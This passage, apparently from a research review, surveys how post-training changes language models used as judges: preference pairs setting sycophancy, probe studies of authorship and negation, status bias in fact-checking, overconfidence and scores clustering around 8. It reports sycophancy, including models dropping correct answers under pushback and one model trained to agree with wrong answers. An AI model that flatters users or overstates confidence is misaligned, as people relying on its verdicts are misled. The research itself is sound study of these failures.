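The direction also reversed in Tülu 3, but without that damage. For the official DPO stage, its developers built preference pairs from a pool of models and had a GPT model judge them. That stage lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, with Qwen3 32B's answers preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, the rate rose to 27.0%. Accuracy stayed at about 58% in both cases.

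The relation between reward and log-odds suggests why. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give answer y. Anything that C does more often than R earns reward, whether or not it improves an answer. Qwen3 32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers under pushback and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. The researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

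The "content" that sets the direction is a statistical difference between two large sets of answers, which a person reading the pairs one by one would probably miss. Only 11 examples in the full Instruct data have a user correcting a fact, and in all 11 both answers accept the correction. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored every pair for agreement with the user, the preferred answers agreed very slightly less than the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the behavior.

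Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how strong such a difference can be. Take any feature that should be irrelevant, such as bullet points, and let p_C and p_R be the shares of the two models' answers that have it. Someone who saw only this feature could guess which answer was the preferred one with accuracy

1/2 + |p_C − p_R| / 2

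If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from its bullet points is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models won't help, because the gap stays the same. An overall gap of zero can also mislead. If the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in code, the gaps can cancel on average, but a model in training can still learn each one.

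When answers come from many models and a judge chooses between them on quality, a model that uses many bullet points sometimes writes the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one. Bullet points then lose most of their value for predicting which answer is preferred, but they keep some if better models use more of them. This may be why the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo raised sycophancy less than the Qwen pairs but still raised it, since more capable models are often more sycophantic too.

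The same can happen with verdicts. Suppose the preferred model answers "No" to unanswerable questions 60% of the time and the rejected model 40%. Then 60% of the "No" answers in the pairs are preferred ones, and DPO makes "No" more likely. This may be why Olmo 3.1 32B leans toward "No", but that is a guess, because Fornasiere and colleagues did not trace the lean to the pairs.

It does matter whether the algorithm pushes the model away from the rejected answers as well as toward the preferred ones. Imitating the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while all six alternatives that also push away from the rejected answers matched or exceeded DPO. Contrasting two answers amplifies the difference between them, and the pairs determine which way the model moves.

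### Shifts that begin before DPO

Olmo, like the two smaller models in Parikh's study, changed mainly at SFT. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined Olmo checkpoints on hiring, a task close to grading because the model has to weigh up applicants. Age-related bias became significantly worse at SFT and hardly changed at DPO or in the final stage. SFT also brought the largest increase in the influence of the applicants' human capital, which is relevant to hiring. DPO raised the influence of human capital further and reduced that of demographic traits.

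*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a more gradual pattern in Olmo 3 7B. SFT roughly doubled the total proportion of bias to 35.8%, DPO raised it to 46.2%, and the final stage raised it to 51.5%. Much of what the study calls deep bias was already present after pretraining.

These results show that judgments do not always shift at DPO. They are less of a problem for the claim about direction, because the examples used in SFT can also favor one direction. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that SFT moved four models the same way, which is consistent with this explanation if the SFT datasets were similar. But none of these studies changed only the SFT data, so the evidence that SFT data decides the direction is much weaker than the evidence that preference pairs do.

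### From these tests to real judges

Almost all the stage-by-stage evidence comes from Olmo and Tülu, which are not fully independent. They share a developer, and the Olmo 3 preference data reuse several of Tülu 3's prompt sets. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial models that do much of the world's grading. The commercial models may also have gone through training steps that the open recipes lack. Parikh tested 106 models and found a sign of this. Many recent commercial models agreed less when a user added "right?", but no checkpoint of the open models clearly did.

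The tasks also differ from grading. A coin flip and the choice of a cat's name have no correct answer, so they can show that a model favors some answers but not whether it has become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The four main studies come closest to grading with DRUID, the third dataset that Wangsajaya and colleagues used, in which the model decides whether a text supports a claim. On DRUID, the direction of the shift matched the preference data less consistently than in question answering.

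*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct specifically to judge, first with SFT and then with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. SFT reduced the judge's measured bias only slightly, and GRPO produced most of the improvement. Without the training examples designed to counter bias, the same two stages left roughly twice as much bias. The algorithm mattered as well as the data for this judge, perhaps because training rewarded its verdicts directly, so the effect did not have to carry over from chat.

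## Does the model stop telling cases apart, or only answer differently?

When a model's verdicts get worse after training, it may have lost the information it needs, or it may still have that information but no longer use it correctly. Researchers often can't tell which from the verdicts alone. With an open model, they can also record its internal states after it reads a text and before it answers a question about it.

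### Reading a model's internal states

At every token of a prompt, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, its internal state at that position, and updates the list in each of its several dozen layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from one of these lists. To build a probe for rule-breaking posts, a researcher runs the model on labeled posts, records the state h at one layer and position, and chooses weights w and a constant b that make

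p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

high for violations and low for harmless posts. The researcher then tests the probe on new posts.

A yes/no answer comes from a similar calculation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that a model limited to the words "yes" and "no" answers "yes" whenever u·h is above zero, where h is the state after the last layer and u is the output weights for "yes" minus those for "no". Researchers can therefore compare how well the probe and u·h rank the same posts. If both rank them well but the verdicts are poor, the cut-off is in the wrong place. If only the probe ranks them well, the fault is in the readout, the step from internal state to answer. If neither does, the model probably lacks the information, or at least a linear classifier can't find it.

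The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from labels which features go with which class. If it is more accurate than the model's answers, the internal states must contain features that separate the cases, but the model may never have computed the right answer.

### Who wrote this text?

Laubrock made this comparison by having models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The study tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, on three sets of German texts: 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Both versions of each model answered the same plain prompt. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC of their log-odds for "AI", so it did not depend on the choice of cut-off.

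The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' answers separated them poorly, and most were already near chance before post-training, which then lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

| Sensitivity (d′) of the answers | Authorship, base | Authorship, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
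|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.09 | −0.52 | +0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.42 | −0.02 | +1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.16 | −0.61 | +4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.20 | +0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | +0.09 | −0.27 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | +0.19 | +0.13 | +4.54 | 3.80 |

(The authorship figures are averages over the three sets of texts. For the negated statements, a second test described below, 4.54 is the highest possible value.)

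Results varied a lot around the average. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text set, but it fell with all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings in only 8. Where intermediate checkpoints existed, most of the drop came at SFT, and preference fine-tuning added little. One exception was the chat version of OLMo 3, whose d′ on the chat messages went from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO.

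Most of the information survived post-training. Probes trained on a base model's states for the text itself worked almost as well on the post-trained version. But at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, probes for four of the six models did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training, by up to 0.90. The information was also shallow, since a classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes.

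### Why a threshold can't explain verdicts below chance

After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it tended to give higher odds of "AI" to human-written segments than to AI-written ones. As with GPT-5.4-mini in the pilot study, a general lean toward one answer can't be the cause, because such a lean wouldn't change how the segments rank by those odds.

Suppose the two bell curves are equally wide, but the curve for AI texts lies one standard deviation below the curve for human texts. With the cut-off midway between them, the judge labels 31% of AI texts and 69% of human texts as AI. Lowering the cut-off by one standard deviation raises these rates to 69% and 93%, and raising it by one lowers them to 7% and 31%. At all three cut-offs, the judge labels human texts as AI more often than it does AI texts. The midway cut-off would normally be the best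 one for an even mix of human and AI texts, but here it makes 69% of the verdicts wrong.

Such a judge can look as if it only has a bad threshold. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 combinations of checkpoint and text set, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Someone who saw only those verdicts might well try a new cut-off, but a judge with a negative d′ would then do worse than chance. Reversing the answers would also be risky. Post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chat messages but +0.68 on the textbook summaries, so a reversal would improve its verdicts on the messages and worsen them on the summaries.

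On the chat messages, most post-trained models gave higher odds of "AI" to messages with long words and many adjectives and nouns. But the students' messages had more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suggests that the models may rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, though the study can't test this. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt helped most models, which suggests that part of the problem was a correctable mistake about which features indicate AI. Even with these examples, the post-trained models did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

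### A judgment that post-training repaired

The same kind of training can also improve a readout. Laubrock gave the models 748 pairs of true and false statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models separated true from false perfectly. The answers of some base models were much worse, and Apertus ranked the statements below chance. Post-training brought every model to a d′ of at least 3.10, although two of the six had started at the maximum and one of those got slightly worse. (The two Gemma base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their starting values are less reliable.)

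Laubrock took a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated statements. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked false negated statements above true ones. This hints that the models may have answered wrongly because they relied on whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". After SFT, the same probe ranked the statements correctly.

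Laubrock then searched the SFT data for examples of both tasks and found 2,685 requests in OLMo 2's data to judge a statement true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search could have missed some wordings, and a difference between two tasks doesn't prove that the examples caused the repair.

To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. The labels on these judgments were correct in one version and random in another.

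| Sensitivity (d′) after fine-tuning | No added judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels improved the model's answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on chat messages. The probes hardly changed, and at the last position they separated the chat messages about as well as before. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chat messages in reverse. Its scores for individual messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 when the model was fine-tuned on random labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels had taught the model to answer based on the features that mark AI-written news,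 which led to wrong answers on chat messages.

So a small amount of data can plausibly set the direction of a readout. This does not explain why the official OLMo 2 got worse at judging authorship, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that drop.

### Where the change sits

To locate the change within the network, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This works without further training because both checkpoints descend from the same weights. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version, d′ was 0.59. With the first 8 from the SFT version and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. The weights responsible for the change were therefore in the early layers, far from the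 output.

The exact numbers should be read with some caution because both hybrids scored outside the range of the two originals. Taking only the first layer from the SFT version gave a d′ of 0.73, better than either original, and nobody has explained why.

Activation patching copies internal states instead of weights. Laubrock ran two checkpoints on the same prompt and, at one layer, replaced one model's states with the other's at chosen positions. A language model reads from left to right, so information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. At layer 16, swapping the states of the text changed almost nothing in OLMo 2 or Apertus. Swapping the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. Post-training had changed how the model used the text when processing the question.

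Sometimes the representation of the text did change, though. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states for the text accounted for roughly a fifth to two thirds of the difference on authorship. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying the SFT version's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the repair, with every later layer unchanged. SFT had improved how the model encoded a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the better encoding.

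Training can also adjust a mechanism built in pretraining. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." They traced the hint's effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their values without the hint undid 69–92% of the answers the hint had changed. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into the post-trained model made little difference, so post-training had not built the behavior into them.

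Most base models already followed hints when they read the question as plain text. In the chat format they rarely answered correctly, so a hint had few correct answers to overturn, and post-training looked more harmful than it was. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 general examples, none with a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in the chat format. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened this tendency in 12 of 13 tests. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after that stage, the effect of a user's suggested answer moved 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The attention heads matter much less for free-form answers, so these results may not carry over to judges that write out their reasoning.

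Models trained to grade also reuse much of what pretraining provides. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) planted single errors in news summaries, such as a swapped name or a wrong tense, and traced how two judges, Themis and Prometheus, arrived at a rating from 1 to 5. In the first 15 of 32 layers, attention compared the error with its surroundings or the article and moved the result to the last position. Later layers turned that result into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The base model behind Themis had a similar structure, but its rating became readable two layers later, and the planted error changed that rating in only about 39% of the summary pairs.

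Vasava and Jiang analyzed only summaries whose rating changed when they added the error, so their account covers errors that a judge catches and does not explain why it misses others. The output step may be a weak point. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes another study in which a shared group of components fed separate, fragile output paths for different answer formats.

### The same information with the opposite effect

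A model can also keep using a piece of information but reverse its effect on the verdict. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models to judge claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Each claim came with an invented profile of its poster, with randomized details such as age, job and star sign. They tested whether a model would call the same claim false more often when the poster was, say, a line cook instead of a company vice president.

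In a comparison of base and post-trained models from six families on 1,792 claims, doubt about posters with lower-status jobs rose reliably after post-training in only two, OLMo 2 32B and Tülu 3 70B, which share post-training data. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B start from the same base model, but only Tülu 3 developed the effect, so the post-training must be responsible. Alibaba's and Mistral's post-training did not produce it either. Google's Gemma 3 failed a preliminary check of whether it took account of a poster's record of false posts, so its result doesn't count.

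The effect was small, at less than one percentage point in both models. On the scale z(p), where p is the probability of "false", it was 0.023 in OLMo 2 and 0.021 in Tülu 3. Two earlier runs on OLMo 2 used other profiles, each covering a different part of the same claims. They gave effects of 0.043 and 0.033, which could slightly exceed one percentage point when p is near 0.5. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. None was harsher on lower-status posters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient toward them.

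Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly from OLMo 2 32B's internal state at every stage of training. To see how the model used this information, AlDahoul and Zaki averaged the difference in internal state between posts that differed only in whether the poster's job was lower- or higher-status. They then added this "status direction" to the model's state as it answered, a technique called steering. In the base model's later layers, this pushed answers toward "true", but after SFT it pushed them toward "false". The effect of a lower-status job on z(p) reversed at the same stage, from −0.009 in the base model to +0.010 after SFT, and was +0.014 in the final model. They fixed their predictions before running this test on 400 new claims.

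At each stage, changing the poster's job changed the verdict in only about 2% of pairs. In the base model, these changes favored lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points overall, and after training they were about balanced. Judged by verdicts alone, training made the model fairer, but its probabilities now slightly favored higher-status posters.

The models did not seem to get worse at telling true claims from false ones. Discernment, the gap in average z(p) between false and true claims, rose in every family, for example from 0.79 to 1.46 in OLMo 2. But this gap would also grow if training only made every answer more extreme, so it is weaker evidence than a rise in d′ would be. This is plausible because the log-odds of Laubrock's models became more extreme after post-training.

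### Whose preferences does the model still represent?

The studies so far had correct answers to check against, but when a judge has to choose the reply people would prefer, the answer depends on which people. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, recorded models' internal states for preferred and rejected replies and compared the averages of the two groups. On three standard preference datasets, the averages already differed in base models, and SFT and preference fine-tuning moved them up to 40% farther apart. On PRISM, which collects preferences from people of many backgrounds, the averages also differed in the base model, but after alignment the difference was much smaller or gone.

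Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences unlike those used in training, which would make aligned models poor judges for people who hold those preferences. If so, the distinction is lost inside the model, and a new threshold on its output could not restore it. But the distance between two averages is an imperfect measure of this loss. A probe may still separate two groups whose averages have moved closer together if the groups have also become less spread out or still differ in a few features.

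They also found that probes could identify preferred replies when small judges could not. When asked directly, Qwen3 0.6B picked the preferred reply in 49.8% of pairs from Nectar, one of the standard datasets, while a probe trained on its internal states with 500 labeled pairs was right 75.3% of the time. Some of this gap comes from the labels, which gave the probe information about what Nectar's raters liked. Larger models did well on Nectar without those labels; Gemma 3 4B, for example, was right in 85.0% of pairs when asked directly.

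### When a new threshold helps

A new cut-off works when the judge's scores already rank the cases well. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme example in Qwen3-0.6B, which had to decide whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, because all its values of u·h lay above the cut-off, and so scored exactly 50%. Those values still ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, not far below the probe's 0.964. One new cut-off, which they chose on one set of logical structures and tested on others, raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by moving the values back around the original cut-off.

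On a task that required following a long path across a grid, the AUC was only 0.54 for u·h and 0.58 for the probe. No cut-off can make such a judge reliable, because there is almost no information to use.

Telling the judge how common each class is is an unreliable way to move its threshold. Base models responded to such a statement too weakly and most post-trained models too strongly, as described earlier, and the size of the response also depends on the wording. When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln 16, about 2.77, for every text. In Laubrock's study, they rose by 10.65 for post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the prompt named the AI share first and by 5.61 when it named the human share first. The rise also differed from text to text, which can change how the model ranks the texts. Changing the cut-off outside the model avoids these problems.

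Using one cut-off for everyone can't remove a bias that depends on the case. The job effect in OLMo 2 32B amounts to a slightly different threshold depending on the poster's job, and moving all the thresholds by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

A new cut-off also requires a graded score, which isn't always available. Only one of the seven commercial models in the fact-checking study gave access to token probabilities, so AlDahoul and Zaki asked the others to rate each claim from 0 to 100. Finally, someone has to check the ranking on labeled cases like those the judge will see. The OLMo 2 model that Laubrock fine-tuned on correct news labels would pass a check on newspaper articles but rank chat messages worse than chance.

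## What happens to a grader's confidence and its numerical scores?

Many uses of a judge depend on its confidence or numerical scores as well as its verdict. A moderation team may send every label with less than 90% confidence to a person, and a translation company may publish any text that scores at least 8 out of 9. Such rules can fail after post-training, which often inflates a model's confidence and can push its scores toward a single number.

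### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's largest base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options and the model only had to pick a letter. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was also well calibrated when judging whether a proposed answer was true, except that it was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1. It had more trouble judging answers it had written itself, and without examples in the prompt it typically gave them about a 50% probability of being true.

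Kadavath and colleagues also tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained from these models with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three different tests. For a choice between two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a stated 95% becomes about 76%. A single temperature can work only if training has multiplied the log-odds by a similar factor everywhere. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

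OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. Developers now rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the documentation of nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. Most later evidence comes from outside researchers, who can usually compare a model before and after post-training only if its developer has released both versions.

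### Six newer models, before and after

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. They gave the base models the questions as plain text, and the post-trained models the same questions both as plain text and in the chat format.

| ECE on MMLU | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
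|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Calibration got worse in all six, although accuracy improved by an average of 3.7 percentage points on plain text and another 1.1 in the chat format. Most of the loss in calibration came from the training, with a little from the chat format. The comparison can't show which training stage was responsible.

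The loss of calibration is at least partly reversible. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 on medical exam questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO. They reduced it to 0.05 by using a base model's confidence as a guide, without any labeled answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, the same method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07.

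### Which stage makes a model overconfident?

There is a theoretical reason to suspect that preference fine-tuning harms calibration more than SFT does. Pretraining and SFT both penalize a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose the answers to which a model gives 70% probability are right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its penalty by shifting some probability to other answers in all those cases. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement, so base models end up calibrated. The objectives of DPO and reinforcement learning don't require a model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right.

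To measure a model's confidence on open-ended questions, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Among three models descended from Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

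This is good evidence against DPO, but it comes from one family of models. In a 2023 analysis summarized by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, Zhu and colleagues instead blamed instruction tuning and synthetic data.

Reasoning before the answer also worsened calibration, even in base models. On grade-school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but far fewer than 100% of the samples reached it, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a model can't predict how likely each answer is before it has worked through the problem. The same could happen to a judge that writes out its reasoning before a verdict, with or without preference fine-tuning.

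Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options or, for open-ended questions, from the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The AUC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average of seven tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
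|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both. They point out that higher accuracy narrows the gap between accuracy and inflated confidence even if the confidence doesn't change. But the only average that got worse was AUC under DPO, which fell slightly. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model. It does show that SFT can correct an overconfident model, at least on the kinds of question used in training.

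The repair made the model's confidence much more useful for setting a cut-off. In one application, the model answered a trivia question, judged its own answer, and looked up documents if its confidence was below the cut-off. Before SFT, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because few confidence values fell between those two cut-offs. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A team that wants to send a fixed share of a judge's verdicts to human reviewers would have the same problem if the judge were overconfident.

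Overconfidence can grow without any training on preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

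The judge that went from 0.60 to 0.92 in the earlier example had this kind of reward. Unless training also rewards variety, any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward as a single one, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they argue that the best possible model puts all its probability on one correct solution. But every optimal model does give wrong answers zero probability on the training problems. If that certainty carries over to new problems, the model will be as sure of its mistakes as of its correct answers.

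### Do reward models favor confident answers?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, proposed a more specific cause. They found that reward models often scored confident replies higher, whether or not they were correct, so reinforcement learning on these scores would teach a model to express high confidence.

Earlier evidence suggested a slightly different preference, for plain statements over both emphatic and hedged ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements that expressed certainty and −1.86 to hedged ones. People relied on the plain statements 86% of the time, the emphatic ones 89% and the hedged ones only 10%. A model trained on that reward might stop hedging without learning to say that it was certain.

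A biased reward model can explain why an assistant's wording becomes more confident, but it can't explain all of the overconfidence found in later work. Ma and colleagues' experiment produced overconfidence without a reward model, and the mechanism that Xiao and colleagues proposed for multiple-choice questions, described earlier, doesn't require a preference for confident language.

A flawed reward doesn't always measurably affect calibration either. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. Despite the paper's title, the trained model's expected calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions was only 0.006 higher than the untrained model's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The training may have been too short to have a larger effect.

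Confident wording and extreme probabilities may also need different remedies. Even at the highest temperatures, the models in *Relying on the Unreliable* expressed certainty more often than they hedged.

### Asking a model how sure it is

One way around distorted token probabilities is to have the model state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after they adjusted the temperature.

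This advice did not hold up in the six newer pairs. In the chat format, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.29 when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probability of the word "true", and 0.61 when the models stated a percentage. For the base models, the figures were 0.10 and 0.39. The test was harsher than the one for GPT-4 because the models had to judge all four options for each question. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that answered "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65. A grader also has to recognize wrong answers, which makes the harsher test more relevant to grading.

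Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own previous turn. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. A tendency to please the user would, by itself, produce the opposite pattern.

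The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these "own" answers. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 198–315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, part of the difference may come from the wording, which changed from "the answer" to "your answer". When a model scores its own output for use in training, presenting that output as the user's text should reduce the inflation but won't remove it.

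### Why Anthropic clamped its labels

Overconfident judgments caused trouble in one of the first large uses of AI feedback, constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed in 2022. In this method, a model compares two replies according to a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one. The probabilities it gives to the two replies become the labels for training a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model.

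Anthropic first used a pretrained model as the grader and had it answer directly. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and training on them worked much better than training on probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. The team then tried having the grader reason before choosing, and switched to an assistant trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful because it wrote better reasoning. This model usually stated in its reasoning which reply was better, so the probabilities for its final answer were close to 0 or 1.

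A model trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Anthropic therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so the team used 40–60% for its main results.

This clamping was a strong correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% implies that the two replies differ by about 4.6 units of reward, while a label of 60% implies a difference of only 0.4. Clamping limits how much the reward model learns from a wrong verdict, though the same reply still wins. It also discards most of the information about which comparisons were close. The effect of preference fine-tuning can't be isolated here, because Anthropic changed the model and added the reasoning at the same time, and it attributed the extreme probabilities to the reasoning.

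### Scores that bunch around 8

Sharper probabilities should also concentrate a grader's numerical scores on the ones it already gives most often. Suppose a model gives a translation an 8 with probability 0.40, a 7 with 0.30, a 6 with 0.20 and a 5 with 0.10. If training multiplies the log-odds between scores by 2.5, the factor implied by Anthropic's temperature correction, the probability of an 8 rises to 0.59.

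Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for bunching in the scores given by base and post-trained versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models scored translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. Each model scored every item ten times from 0 to 9, at a temperature of 0.7, and the team averaged the ten scores. The base models' scores were spread out in different ways, but on translations and corrections the post-trained models' scores clustered around 8, even where the human scores were distributed quite differently.

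To measure the clustering, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

Here x is a score, μ the average score and σ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is high when nearly all scores are close together and a few are far away. If a judge gives 992 of 1,000 translations a score of 8 and the rest a 2, the kurtosis is about 120.

They also calculated the correlation between the models' scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation.

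| | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, post-trained | Correlation, base | Correlation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 4.21 or 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| **Romanian–English** | | | | |
| Gemma | −0.59 | 2.73 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
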